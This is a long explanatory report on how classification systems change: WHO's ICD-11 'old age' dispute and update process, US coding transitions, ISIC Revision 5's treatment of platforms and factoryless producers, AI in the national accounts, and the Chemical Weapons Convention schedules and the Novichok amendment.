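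Psychiatrists and specialists in the care of older people organised against the old age category in 2021. *Not a disease* (Banerjee, Mukhopadhyay, Rabheru and colleagues, 2021), published that October, argued that people of the same age differ enormously in health, and differ more as they get older, so age is a poor guide to what is wrong with a patient or how to treat it. It warned that a doctor who accepts old age as the cause may stop looking for a treatable one. It also argued that the category would hide the diseases older people actually have, making them harder to track, and that the anti-ageing industry would use the code to sell the promise of eternal youth.

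Some critics accepted that WHO had not meant to call old age a disease, but complained that an overwhelming number of professionals and members of the public understood the term that way. They asked WHO to replace "old age" with frailty, a state of reduced reserves that doctors can measure and that predicts death and the need for care better than age does.

The campaign spread quickly. Brazilians argued about the code in the national media under the slogan "Velhice não é doença" ("old age is not a disease"), and the president of the International Association of Gerontology and Geriatrics asked national societies to protest. Cano-Gutierrez and colleagues gave the position of the Latin American academy of medicine for older people in *Old age and the new ICD-11*. They pointed out that the ICD had never listed only diseases, so listing old age did not by itself make it a disease. But they wanted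 WHO to stop presenting it as a symptom or an abnormal finding.

Rabheru, Byles and Kalache (2022) report in *How "old age" was withdrawn as a diagnosis from ICD-11* that the campaigners met WHO's ICD-11 committee in October 2021, then filed a proposal on its public platform offering three replacements: senescence, frailty, and "ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity". Intrinsic capacity means all the physical and mental abilities a person can draw on. WHO chose the third option and removed "old age" from the title and the index. It also changed "pathological" to "biological" in the definition of the extension code. The longevity foundation's article had reported in January that the extension code was unchanged, so WHO may have changed it after the title.

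The campaigners first asked for the term "frailty", but WHO gave them "intrinsic capacity", a term from its own programme on healthy ageing. Rabheru and colleagues, who had run the campaign, were content with this because the term directs attention to what a person can still do and might recover. Their account comes from the side that won, but their opponents describe the new title in the same words.

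Longevity researchers were dismayed. The biologist David Sinclair complained on Twitter on 6 January 2022, and he and four others, including Alex Zhavoronkov, published a rebuttal arguing that the code had never referred to a person's age in years. They said it was meant to describe biological ageing, the damage that builds up in cells and organs, and to encourage treatments for it. Khaltourina and colleagues added that refusing to treat the problems of older people as medical was itself a form of ageism. The foundation's article was sympathetic to them but also criticised the old code. It argued that ageing is many processes, and that a list of measurable ones, such as the build-up of worn-out cells, would help people developing treatments more than a single label.

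Both sides agreed that a person's age is not a diagnosis. They disagreed about whether the label would bring older patients more care or less, and neither had much evidence because hardly anyone had used ICD-11 yet. Rabheru and colleagues ended by asking for studies of how doctors use the new codes.

WHO changed the name but kept the code number, so a country that had already begun using MG2A did not have to start a new series. Doctors did not have to write anything different either. When Queen Elizabeth II died in September 2022, her death certificate gave "old age" as the only cause.

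### From conferences to a proposal platform

WHO settled the dispute over the "old age" category within months, without a World Health Assembly vote on the new wording. It did so between the Assembly's adoption of ICD-11 and the first weeks after ICD-11 took effect. Under the older system, a country that wanted a different title usually had to wait for the next revision.

| Edition | Adopted | In effect | Years since the previous adoption |
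|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 1948 | 1950 | |
| Seventh | 1956 | 1958 | 8 |
| Eighth | 1966 | 1968 | 10 |
| Ninth | 1976 | 1979 | 10 |
| Tenth | 1990 | 1993 | 14 |
| Eleventh | 2019 | 2022 | 29 |

WHO kept to Bertillon's schedule of a revision about every ten years until 1976. It could later leave 29 years between the tenth and eleventh revisions partly because it had begun updating the tenth in the meantime, so the most urgent additions no longer had to wait. The work involved also grew. Three countries drafted the sixth revision, while the eleventh, begun in 2007, involved more than 300 specialists from 55 countries in 30 working groups.

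WHO now accepts proposals year-round and publishes a new release of ICD-11 every year. Anyone can submit a proposal or comment on someone else's. WHO's staff and advisory committees of experts and national representatives then decide which changes to make. RACmonitor's *Where in the World is ICD-11?* (2023) reports that WHO processed more than 500 proposals between the 2022 and 2023 releases. By May 2026 the total had passed 18,000, from contributors in 99 countries, according to WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026). The 2024 release added more than 200 codes for allergens. WHO's *ICD-11 2026 Release* (2026), published in February, refined clinical content and added more extension codes.

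The current system is far more open than the 1948 process, but it mainly helps people who know about it. The campaign against the category "old age" had professional associations on several continents, a journal to publish in and a meeting with the committee. Patients with a rare disease and no organisation can file the same form, but they have none of these advantages.

Yearly releases also make figures harder to compare over time. Because small changes add up, WHO now publishes correspondence tables between releases of ICD-11, as well as between ICD-10 and ICD-11, but it warns that none of them can convert old data automatically. The Nomenclature Regulations give members six months to object to a revision that the Assembly adopts, but they provide no such right for the yearly releases, on which the Assembly doesn't vote.

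WHO can also add a disease to its classification in much less than a year. It declared an international emergency over a new coronavirus on 30 January 2020, and its classification advisers agreed on a code, U07.1, the next day. The disease did not get the name COVID-19 until 11 February. WHO could do this because ICD-10 reserves a block of unassigned codes for new diseases, much as the drafters of 1948 had left gaps in their numbering. Hospital software already accepted the code, so WHO only had to announce what it stood for. In March, WHO added U07.2 for patients whom doctors had diagnosed without a positive test, and it later added codes for lasting symptoms and reactions to vaccines.

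Even so, countries used the codes differently. The United States brought U07.1 into its hospital records on 1 April 2020, six months ahead of its normal schedule, but never used U07.2. Its statisticians counted a death under U07.1 even if the certificate called COVID-19 only "probable". A country that used both codes and reported only U07.1 would have appeared to have fewer deaths than the United States even if their epidemics were the same. The two-code system did let its users see how many of their cases had been confirmed by a test.

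### What the change to ICD-10 did to American figures

When the United States began coding deaths under ICD-10 in 1999, the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), which compiles the figures, used dual coding to measure the break. It took most of the death certificates from 1996, already coded under ICD-9, and coded them again under ICD-10. For each cause, it then divided the number of deaths under ICD-10 by the number under ICD-9 to get a comparability ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the change of edition made no difference to the number of deaths assigned to that cause. In the imaginary country with the new dementia category, heart disease had a ratio of 280 ÷ 300, or 0.93.

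Robert Anderson and colleagues at NCHS published the first results in 2001. The largest causes of death hardly changed, with ratios of 0.99 for heart disease and 1.01 for cancer. Two other causes changed a great deal, as the table shows.

| | Influenza and pneumonia | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in 1998, under ICD-9 | 91,871 | 22,725 |
| Comparability ratio | 0.6982 | 1.5536 |
| Deaths in 1998, converted to ICD-10 | 64,144 | 35,306 |
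| Deaths in 1999, under ICD-10 | 63,730 | 44,536 |
| Change in the published figures | −31% | +96% |
| Change after conversion | −1% | +26% |

The published number of deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell by almost a third in a year, almost entirely because of a new coding rule. Pneumonia often kills patients who are already dying of something else, such as a stroke. Under ICD-10, coders more often had to record the earlier illness as the cause of death, which moved these deaths to other categories.

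Alzheimer's deaths seemed to double, largely because ICD-10 included cases that ICD-9 had classified as presenile dementia. Converting the 1998 count to ICD-10 still leaves a rise of 26 per cent. Some of that may be real, and some probably reflects doctors becoming more willing to write "Alzheimer's" on a certificate, which comparing the two editions cannot detect. The conversion ratios also came from deaths in 1996, so applying them to 1998 assumes that doctors filled in certificates the same way in both years.

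Dual coding is expensive because staff have to classify well over a million deaths twice, and few countries can do it on this scale. Without it, a government that adopts a new edition cannot tell how much of each change in its figures is real and how much comes from the new classification. This gives statistical offices a strong reason to put off the switch.

### How many countries use ICD-11

There is no reliable 2026 count of the countries implementing ICD-11. WHO's fact sheet gives 132 countries "at various stages of implementation", but that may be out of date, because WHO had published the same total in May 2024. At that time, 72 countries had started work, including translation, 50 were running or expanding pilots, and 14 were collecting or reporting data. These groups add up to 136, so some countries were in more than one.

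*Bridging the gaps* (2026), an article in the journal *Informatics and Health*, reports that more than 180 countries have started moving to ICD-11, with 70 at an advanced stage or already producing data. These figures could be consistent with WHO's if the article counts early interest as a start, but "advanced" is vague and could include countries that have not yet coded any deaths with ICD-11.

WHO's fact sheet gives a more direct measure of use. Over three months in 2026, countries sent 70,000 death certificates through WHO's online coding service, about half of one per cent of the roughly 15 million deaths worldwide in that time. Countries can also code offline, so the true share is higher, but they almost certainly still code most deaths under ICD-10. WHO stopped maintaining that edition in 2018, although it has promised to add emergency codes to both editions in any future pandemic.

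### The American version after the US left WHO

Many countries use national modifications, which are versions of the ICD with extra detail for their own hospitals. US hospitals and doctors use the American one, ICD-10-CM, to report diagnoses when they bill insurers. It came into use only in October 2015, 25 years after the Assembly endorsed ICD-10 (NCVHS, 2021). The United States had switched its death statistics 16 years earlier. Only one office had to change for that switch, while every hospital, surgery and insurer in the country used the billing codes. Doctors' organisations objected to the cost, and in 2014 Congress voted to delay the change by another year.

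The two uses also have different legal foundations. In slides, NCVHS (2024) described using ICD-11 to code deaths as a requirement of WHO membership. To use it for billing, the government would have to issue a rule under American law.

CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) then announced the country's exit from WHO on 22 January 2026, blaming WHO's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic and a failure to reform. The announcement did not mention the ICD. According to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*, WHO will not consider the withdrawal complete until the United States pays the $278 million it owes. The two sides therefore disagree on whether the country is still a member and whether the Nomenclature Regulations still bind it. Since the regulations carry no penalty, the answer may have little effect on American death statistics.

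Copyright could limit how countries revised disease categories. NCHS explained in its *International Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision, Clinical Modification (ICD-10-CM)* that WHO owns ICD-10 and had authorised an American adaptation for government purposes, on condition that any changes followed WHO's conventions.

So far the American version has carried on as before. According to CDC's *ICD-10 Coordination and Maintenance Committee*, anyone can propose a code, two federal agencies present the proposals at a public meeting, and the health department then decides. The agenda for the first meeting after the exit, in CDC's *ICD-10 Coordination and Maintenance Committee Meeting* (2026), lists presenters from universities, a children's hospital, a drug company and a contact lens maker. Because insurers pay by code, a company may gain a good deal from a separate code for the condition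 its product treats.

Some of the proposals would move a disease out of a residual category. A patients' organisation asked for a code for congenital hyperinsulinism, in which a baby's pancreas makes too much insulin. Doctors currently have to record it under "other hypoglycemia", together with the harmless low blood sugar that some children get after a long time without food, so nobody can count the babies with the disease. At the time of the meeting, NCHS was not accepting new proposals for very rare and genetic conditions while it worked out principles for classifying them, but it expected to accept them again for the March 2027 meeting.

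Another proposal showed how far a national version can depart from the international one. Kurt Miceli, medical director of Do No Harm, an American group that campaigns against medical gender transition for minors, presented codes for "gender identity disorder, in remission" and for people who have transitioned or detransitioned. AOA's *ICD-10 & ICD-11 Updates*, a guide for osteopathic doctors, lists codes of this kind among the 190 new ones that took effect on 1 October 2026, less than seven months after the meeting. The remission code is in the chapter on mental disorders. ICD-11 had renamed the subject "gender incongruence" and moved it from that chapter to a new one on sexual health, because WHO's advisers thought the old placement added to the stigma. The code for congenital hyperinsulinism was not among the October additions, though it could still follow in 2027.

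An American move to ICD-11 looks distant. In *Urgent Need for a Central Coordinating Entity for Planning and Adopting ICD-11* (2024), NCVHS told the health secretary that no office was in charge of it, after similar appeals in 2019 and 2021 had gone without follow-up. The committee warned that other countries were already negotiating how to use ICD-11 for hospital records, and that the results could put the United States at a disadvantage if nobody represented it. The technical obstacles are smaller than they were for ICD-10. The AOA cites National Library of Medicine research that found ICD-11 could express more than 90 per cent of the American codes, often by combining a general code with extension codes. For example, a doctor could record a broken arm with one code for the fracture and another for its exact position.

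The United States would need WHO's permission to make its own changes, and would have to work with WHO to decide which combinations of codes its hospitals should use. According to the AOA, the formal process would take several years and has not begun.

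## Classifying industries as the economy changes

New kinds of business appear more often than new diseases, so statisticians who count firms must often decide whether they are seeing a new industry or an old one that works differently. Their common scheme is the International Standard Industrial Classification of All Economic Activities (ISIC), which the UN first adopted in 1948. No rule like WHO's Nomenclature Regulations requires countries to use ISIC, but according to the UN Statistics Division's *Introduction to ISIC*, most either use it directly or have built their own scheme from it.

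### How ISIC sorts a firm

ISIC has four levels: sections, divisions, groups and classes. A tomato farm falls in section A (agriculture, forestry and fishing), division 01 (crops and animals), group 011 (crops that farmers replant each season) and class 0113 (vegetables, melons and root crops).

Statisticians put each firm in a single class, according to its principal activity. In training slides, the UN Statistics Division (2025) defines this as the activity that contributes most to the firm's value added, which is roughly its sales minus what it buys from other firms. Suppose a furniture company buys imported chairs for $9 million and resells them for $10 million. It also makes tables, which it sells for $5 million after spending $2 million on materials. Reselling adds $1 million of value and making tables adds $3 million, so the company is classed as a manufacturer, although two-thirds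 of its sales come from reselling. If its supplier cut the price of the chairs to $6 million, reselling would add $4 million. The company and all its staff would then be counted under retail, and recorded manufacturing employment would fall although nobody had changed jobs.

Statisticians can limit such jumps by classifying smaller units, for instance by counting the company's workshop and showroom separately, but they often lack the data. They also classify each unit by what it does, so a shipyard that only dismantles ships is not counted as a shipbuilder.

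The EU and North America have their own industry classifications. EU law requires member states to use NACE, whose divisions are identical to ISIC's, with finer categories below them, so a French total for a division can go straight into a UN table. Canada, Mexico and the United States released the first North American Industry Classification System (NAICS) in 1997. The three countries generally share the first five digits of its six-digit codes and must all agree to change them, while each country decides the sixth alone. NAICS groups businesses purely by how they produce things, whereas ISIC also considers what they produce and what it is for, so the two match only in part.

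### From Revision 4 to Revision 5

The UN revised ISIC in 1958, 1968 and 1989, made a smaller update called Revision 3.1 in 2002, and approved Revision 4 in 2006. The Statistical Commission endorsed Revision 5 in March 2023. The 17 years between Revisions 4 and 5 were within the 15 to 20 that Hoffmann and Chamie had recommended. But Apple released the first iPhone the year after Revision 4 was approved, and much of the business that grew up around smartphones did not clearly fit that revision's categories.

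The process began in 2019, when the UN asked countries and international organisations what needed changing and compiled their answers into a list of issues. In 2021 the Commission authorised the revision and approved a task team to carry it out under UNCEISC, its committee of classification experts. The team collected further issues from specialists in fields such as energy, prices and the environment, and brought in experts on national accounts, the balance of payments and finance. It met online and used a wiki between meetings.

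Because the list was too long to settle at once, the team started with the sections, divisions and groups. It consulted countries on them in January and February 2022 and got the Commission's endorsement that year. It worked systematically through the classes only after that. The UN Statistics Division's *Note on the complete draft structure of ISIC Rev. 5* (2022) reports that the team created new categories in response to some of the many proposals, only reworded the explanatory notes or the index for others, and put off the rest for further study.

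UNCEISC approved the full draft in October 2022, and the Statistics Division opened a second global consultation in December, three months before the Commission's vote. That left countries little time to change a category they disliked. The consultation also collected topics for a research agenda for later revisions, where a large objection probably had a better chance of being addressed.

The explanatory notes took another year, and the correspondence table between the two editions was not ready until October 2024. *Update on the Finalization of ISIC, Rev. 5* (Qian, 2024), a presentation to UNCEISC, reports that 288 of the table's 603 entries link one old class to one new class. The other entries involve splits, mergers or both. For example, the drafters moved the growing of chillies and peppers from the class for spices to the class for vegetables, which changed both classes. Counting entries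 overstates the change, because a class that was split appears more than once. Roughly two-thirds of Revision 4's 419 classes carried over one to one.

### Online shops, platforms and financial technology

Revision 4 separated shops from retailers that sold in other ways, such as by mail order or online, and divided the shops into much finer categories. By the time it was revised, most retailers sold both in shops and in other ways. A clothes shop whose business gradually moved to its website could have changed category while selling the same clothes to the same people. The task team dropped the distinction and sorted retailers by the products they mainly sell.

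Platforms that only connect buyers and sellers were harder to classify. A site may take bookings for rooms it does not own, or pass orders to restaurants it does not run. Revision 4 listed only the intermediaries that were common when it was written. An expert group later issued an interim ruling, but national statistical offices generally coded these companies by their own rules or interpretations, so two countries could classify the same business differently.

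The task team defined intermediaries as businesses that help buyers and sellers trade, for a fee or commission, without supplying or owning the goods or services being traded. A website that buys shoes and resells them is therefore a retailer, while one that passes the order to a shoe shop and keeps 10 per cent is an intermediary. An intermediary can also earn its money from advertisers. The definition leaves out finance, which has its own rules.

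The team created separate classes for intermediaries in the industries they serve, such as accommodation, although some experts would have put them all in a single division. An agency that finds rooms for travellers by telephone belongs in the same class as a website that does so. No line in ISIC therefore shows the size of the platform economy, although the team acknowledged that governments badly wanted to identify these activities. Statisticians who need that figure have to add up the classes and then use a survey to find out which businesses work online. The team left open the possibility of a single division once more data exist.

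Financial technology companies got no new class because the task team concluded that most of them offered existing services in a new way. A company that lends money through a phone app is a lender and goes in Section L with the banks. A company that sells fraud-detection software to banks is a technology supplier. The team's 2022 note put such suppliers in Section J, but the introduction that the Commission endorsed in 2024 puts them in the new Section K, with computer programming. The note probably used the old lettering, since Section J covered all of information and communication until Revision 5 split it in two.

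The task team refused to treat digital technology as a reason for a separate category, whether for shops, platforms or lenders. The argument is mostly about stability. If using an app moved a bank into a new class, the figures for banking would fall as banks modernised, and the new class would eventually contain nearly all banks.

The principle does not apply when technology changes the activity itself. The team took downloads and streaming out of retail because a business that sells files needs no stock or transport. A website that sells printed books therefore counts as a bookshop, while one that sells only downloads is grouped with social networks and other content distributors. NAICS gives technology more weight because it groups industries by production process. Statistics Canada's *Revising the North American Industry Classification (NAICS) Canada 2022 Version 1.0* (2026) announces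 new industries for generating electricity from sources such as solar, wind and biomass, although customers receive the same electricity from each.

### Manufacturers without factories

A factoryless goods producer designs and sells a product but contracts out all the physical production. *A Step in the Right Direction*, from the think tank Economic Policy Institute, gives Apple and Nike as examples.

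Revision 4 relied on who owned the materials. A fashion company that hired a contractor to make its clothes counted as a manufacturer if it bought the cloth itself, but not if the contractor did. For Revision 5, the task team also considered who owned the design and other intellectual property, and whether the company had some control over production, such as checking quality. It did not matter whether the contractor belonged to the same corporate group.

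The team thought it would be useful to show these companies separately, but decided against it because the practices of statistical offices and the advice of experts suggested that it was not yet feasible. The companies therefore stay in the manufacturing class they would be in if they ran the factory themselves. An employment figure for shoemaking can include machinists at one firm and designers and marketing staff at another, and a reader cannot tell them apart.

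The United States had already tried to settle the question. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Keeping NAICS Relevant* explains that American agencies classified these companies inconsistently. Some counted them as manufacturers if intellectual property made up much of the product's value, and others counted them as wholesalers because they had no factories. In 2011 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal statistics, told agencies to classify them all in manufacturing by 2017.

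The committee that had recommended this argued that the companies brought together everything needed to make a product and took the risk of selling it. It also wanted their classification to stay the same when they moved production from a foreign contractor to a domestic one. The bureau expected employment to rise in manufacturing and fall in wholesale trade and company management, with no change in the national total. It also expected the injury rate in manufacturing to fall, since the companies' employees did less dangerous work.

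Opponents saw the plan as a way to make American manufacturing look healthier than it was. The Economic Policy Institute argued that it would inflate manufacturing output and jobs, shrink the reported trade deficit in goods and possibly weaken laws that favour American-made products. The bureau's explanation answers part of the complaint about trade. Under new international accounting rules, the national accounts would treat a foreign contractor's work as an imported service, but the ordinary trade statistics would still record goods when they crossed the border.

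In *Withdrawing proposal for a Factoryless Goods Producer Classification in NAICS 2017*, PMPA, an association of American manufacturers, used the principal-activity rule to argue against the plan. It argued that if a company produces nothing, its main activity must be wholesale. The plan's supporters would reply that a company can add most of its value through design, which is neither wholesale nor factory work.

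More than 40 members of Congress signed letters about the plan, and OMB received about 22,000 comments on it. OMB withdrew the requirement in August 2014. OMB's *2017 North American Industry Classification System (NAICS) Revision* (2014) attributes the withdrawal mainly to problems with trial questions about outsourced production in the 2012 Economic Census, a survey of American businesses. After interviewing companies that had answered the questions, officials found the results too inconsistent to identify the factoryless ones reliably.

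OMB also cited the number of comments, although Statistics Canada, its partner in NAICS, holds that the volume of comments does not determine the outcome. The failed questions alone would probably have stopped the plan, because an agency cannot reclassify companies it cannot identify. OMB announced years of further research, but the UN's task team met the same obstacle in 2022 and put the subject on its research agenda. The American and UN experts largely agreed on where these companies belonged, but neither group had a reliable way to identify them.

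### How often to revise

After the long wait for Revision 5, UNCEISC recommended revising ISIC every five years, as the North American countries already do with NAICS. It argued that statistical offices could plan for regular revisions, and that experts could deal with new issues before they piled up.

Countries worried about the cost. According to the UN Statistical Commission's *Report of the Committee of Experts on International Statistical Classifications* (2024), the Commission agreed that March that ISIC needed more frequent revision, but it only "noted" the five-year recommendation and acknowledged the concerns about it. It asked UNCEISC to work out how a regular cycle would operate and to report back by 2028.

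The timetable for Revision 5 shows why countries were cautious. Before a statistical office can publish figures under a new edition, it must adapt its national scheme, recode the companies in its business register and redesign its surveys. The UN Statistics Division's draft *Implementation Plan for ISIC Rev.5* (2023) gave expected dates of 2025 for adapting national schemes, 2026 for updating registers and 2027 for starting to use the new edition in statistics. On a five-year cycle, Revision 6 would be due in 2028, one year after the first figures under Revision 5.

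Rich countries struggle with this pace too. The US Census Bureau plans to finish moving most of its business surveys to the 2022 edition of NAICS by the end of 2027, the year the next edition is due. Countries with few statisticians would find it harder. The draft plan suggested that statistical offices in developed countries each lend one member of staff for two weeks, which is very little help for a country that has to reclassify its whole economy.

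Keeping outdated categories also does harm. The American committee that advises on NAICS weighs the expense of changing categories and the resulting breaks in the figures against the harm of missing important changes in the economy, according to the Census Bureau's *NAICS Update Process Fact Sheet*. Governments that keep an old edition for 17 years suffer that harm, though it doesn't show up as an expense.

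Even a short revision cycle does not ensure that the categories keep up with the economy. During the Canadian review for 2027, someone said the NAICS subsector for data centres needed to be revisited because of their growing role in AI and cloud computing. Statistics Canada had only begun its research, and the three countries had not discussed the subject in their meetings. The agency postponed the question to the next revision, due in 2032 on the present cycle.

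The UN Statistical Commission took no decision on the ISIC cycle when it met in March 2026. Its *Report on the fifty-seventh session* (2026) records only a request for more technical help for countries adopting the new edition, so the 2028 deadline stands. A permanent task team now maintains ISIC between revisions. It has released the correspondence table, the research agenda and four standard ways of regrouping ISIC categories, including one for the informal economy, according to the Commission's *Report of the Committee of Experts on International Statistical Classifications* (2025). Officials have also discussed updating ISIC more continuously, which would bring it closer to WHO's yearly releases of the ICD.

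### AI in the national accounts

Statisticians have already agreed one international definition of AI, though for a narrow purpose. The System of National Accounts, the UN's standard for calculating GDP, sets out what counts as production and investment. The 2008 edition did not mention AI. The UN's Economic and Social Council adopted a new edition in June 2025 without a vote, according to the record for its *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025).

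The group that prepared the change compared seven existing definitions, including those of the OECD, Eurostat and the US standards agency, before writing its own. It found that all seven described a system or technology that works with some autonomy, either alone or inside a device. *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, a presentation by an IMF official (Strassner, 2024), gives the endorsed wording. It defines AI as a computer program running a system that can recognise, reason, communicate and predict, "simulating" the human forms of the first three. An earlier draft used "emulating".

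The definition lets countries show how much of their investment in software goes to AI. For example, a statistical office could report $50 billion of investment in software, of which $8 billion was AI. The Advisory Expert Group on National Accounts' *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the National Accounts* (2022) summarises a global consultation in which about two-thirds of the 48 respondents thought greater visibility for AI was of medium or high relevance to their economies.

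Much of the work was deciding what to leave out. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts* recommends that a company valuing AI it built for its own use leave out the cost of the training data, which is recorded in a separate category to avoid counting it twice. But a company that sells its AI will set a price that covers the data, so the same program could have a higher value in the accounts when its maker sells it. AI built into a machine counts as part of the machine, so a farmer's purchase of a self-driving tractor is recorded as investment in a tractor and not in AI.

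The working group expected that companies could identify their AI spending by looking for features such as a capacity for reasoning. That seems optimistic, because American companies gave unreliable answers about whether they had outsourced their production, and it is probably harder for an accountant to decide whether a program reasons. Strassner listed trial estimates of AI's value as a next step, so the definition was written before there was evidence that anyone could apply it consistently.

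The working group considered the need for a separate AI industry in ISIC "less clear (and urgent)". Companies were mostly developing AI in-house or buying it from existing software and consulting firms, so it looked more like a new product than a new line of business. The group instead recommended new categories for AI in the UN's classification of products, where a software firm's AI sales could appear separately from its other sales. For ISIC, it asked only that the drafters consider clarifying where AI belonged.

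That reasoning follows from the principal-activity rule, but it is weaker than it was in 2022. Some large companies now make their money mainly by training AI models and selling access to them. ISIC's classes for software and computing still cover these companies, so the case for a new class depends on whether enough people need separate figures for them to justify breaking the existing statistical series.

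China's statisticians have defined a core AI industry by its technology. *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Core Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2026), a paper for a conference in Malta that June, defines it as goods and services that use data as the key input, computing power as the foundation and algorithmic models as the core technology. The industry comprises computing power services, data services, algorithmic models and devices ("intelligent terminals"). The researchers first count every company in the sectors that fall wholly within the definition. They then add companies from other industries that do AI-related work, which they identify through automated screening and with help from government departments. They have made trial calculations at provincial level.

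The result gives policymakers the single figure for AI that ISIC does not provide. But it depends heavily on how the researchers treat companies for which AI is only part of the business. If a carmaker with an output of $100 billion earns $5 billion from driving software, counting the whole company adds 20 times as much to the AI industry as counting only the software. Another country using the same definition and the same four parts could still get a very different total, unless it also copied the rule for such companies and the way officials choose them.

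## The lists of the Chemical Weapons Convention

Unlike the ICD and ISIC, which mostly help people count, the Chemical Weapons Convention uses its definitions to restrict what governments may make and keep, so a government that wants a forbidden chemical has a reason to read them narrowly. The treaty took effect in 1997, has 193 members and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries it out. All members vote in its Conference of the States Parties, which meets every year, and 41 of them sit on its Executive Council. A Director-General runs the Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff that includes the inspectors.

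### A ban by purpose and three lists

The first of the Convention's two layers is a general definition in Article II, known as the general purpose criterion. In the OPCW's official text, chemical weapons include all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them), "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the types and quantities also fit those purposes, which include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its effect on life processes.

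Under the Convention, a disinfectant is a chemical weapon in an artillery shell but not at a waterworks. Inspectors can also check quantities, which helps when a government lies about its purpose. An army that says it holds a nerve agent to test gas masks is probably telling the truth if it has a few grams, but not if it has ten tonnes.

The second layer is an annex with three lists, called schedules. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or precursors. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that could serve as weapons but also have considerable peaceful uses, with the most widely traded ones in Schedule 3. The schedules determine what members must declare to the OPCW and what its inspectors visit. A state that makes Schedule 1 chemicals must describe the facility, admit inspectors and declare each year's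 planned work in advance. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine are exempt.

Under that exemption, a university laboratory that makes 60 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical for medical research does not have to declare it, while one that makes 150 grams does. But if somebody at the first laboratory makes a single gram to poison a colleague, that gram is a chemical weapon because of its purpose.

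The general definition does not go out of date because it names no chemicals. A newly invented poison becomes a chemical weapon as soon as somebody intends to harm people with it. The definition works a little like a residual category, since it covers poisons that are not on the schedules, but the same ban applies to listed and unlisted poisons. Its weakness is that it depends on intent, which inspectors cannot see. Companies also could not declare every toxic chemical they handle, since that would include a large part of the chemical industry's products.

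The schedules solve that problem. A factory manager can find out in advance what to report, and a laboratory can determine whether a sample is on the list without knowing its intended use. But the schedules cover only what their drafters knew about and were willing to publish.

Even listed chemicals can be hard to recognise. Some entries name one chemical, while others describe a whole family by its structure. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) cites an estimate that the two largest families that members added in 2019 cover about 300 billion possible structures, not counting some further variations that make the number unlimited. A chemist can compare a molecule with the description fairly easily, but many of the officials who apply the rules are not chemists, and a printed index could not list that many structures for them. Kelle reports that software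 to identify the chemicals still needed to be developed, and that governments still had to agree on how to approve it.

### How members change the schedules

Members can amend the main text of the Convention only at a special conference, where a majority of all members must vote in favour and none against. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify the amendment. *Article XV* provides an easier procedure for purely administrative or technical changes to the annexes, and all changes to the schedules follow that procedure.

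Any member can propose a change. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate its consequences, and the Executive Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend that members adopt or reject it. Members then have another 90 days to object. If nobody does, the recommendation stands, and an approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it. The process can take about a year.

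If any member objects, the proposal goes to the next annual Conference. The Conference tries to reach a consensus, but if it fails, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide. A single member can therefore delay a change but not veto it. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, whereas a WHO member can opt out of a new edition of the ICD.

### The amendment after Salisbury

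On 4 March 2018 somebody used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent living in the English city of Salisbury, and his daughter. Both survived. Novichoks are several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. That June, a discarded perfume bottle containing the same agent poisoned two people in nearby Amesbury, one of whom, Dawn Sturgess, died. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement and has consistently denied researching or producing Novichoks.

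The general purpose criterion already made the attack a breach of the Convention, whoever carried it out. But no schedule named the agent, so states had no specific duty to declare work on it. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, Western governments knew about the Novichoks by the 1990s but kept them out of the treaty negotiations because listing them would have put intelligence sources at risk and drawn attention to a new class of weapon. Vil Mirzayanov, a former chemist in the Soviet programme, later described their structures in a book. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered the subject in 2011 but had no information it could verify.

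In April 2018 Russia asked the Director-General to draft a change to the schedules. But only members can propose changes, and none did until October, when the United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal. Russia followed with its own. The table gives the dates for both proposals, mostly from the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention* (2023).

| Step | Time limit | Joint proposal | Russian proposals |
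|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Council's decision | 90 days | 14 January 2019, in favour | 25 February 2019, against |
| Objection | 90 days | April 2019, by Russia | April 2019, by Burundi |
| Conference | Next session | 27 November 2019, adopted | 27 November 2019, adopted without one part |
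| Entry into force | 180 days after notice | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The joint proposal covered two broad families of Novichoks, reportedly including the Salisbury agent's. Russia's proposal had five parts. Two covered only seven chemicals from the same two families. The others covered one more Novichok, two families of carbamates (a different class that affects the nervous system in a similar way), and a group of chemicals that some publications had described as Novichoks. The United States had studied the carbamates as possible weapons during the Cold War but never made weapons from them. Russia, under accusation itself, was probably glad to draw attention to that research.

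The two sides disagreed partly about how broad an entry should be. Russia complained that the joint proposal would cover some chemicals of fairly low toxicity but omit other new agents. Supporters of a broad entry could answer that a weapons chemist could evade a narrow one by changing the molecule slightly. Independent researchers thought neither proposal covered enough.

The Executive Council approved the joint proposal by consensus; Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. This was the first approved change to Schedule 1 since 1997 (Sanders-Zakre, 2019, *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List*). The Council rejected the Russian package, largely because the Secretariat had found that the last group of chemicals did not meet the Convention's criteria for Schedule 1. Russia had submitted all five groups together, so the Council rejected the other four too.

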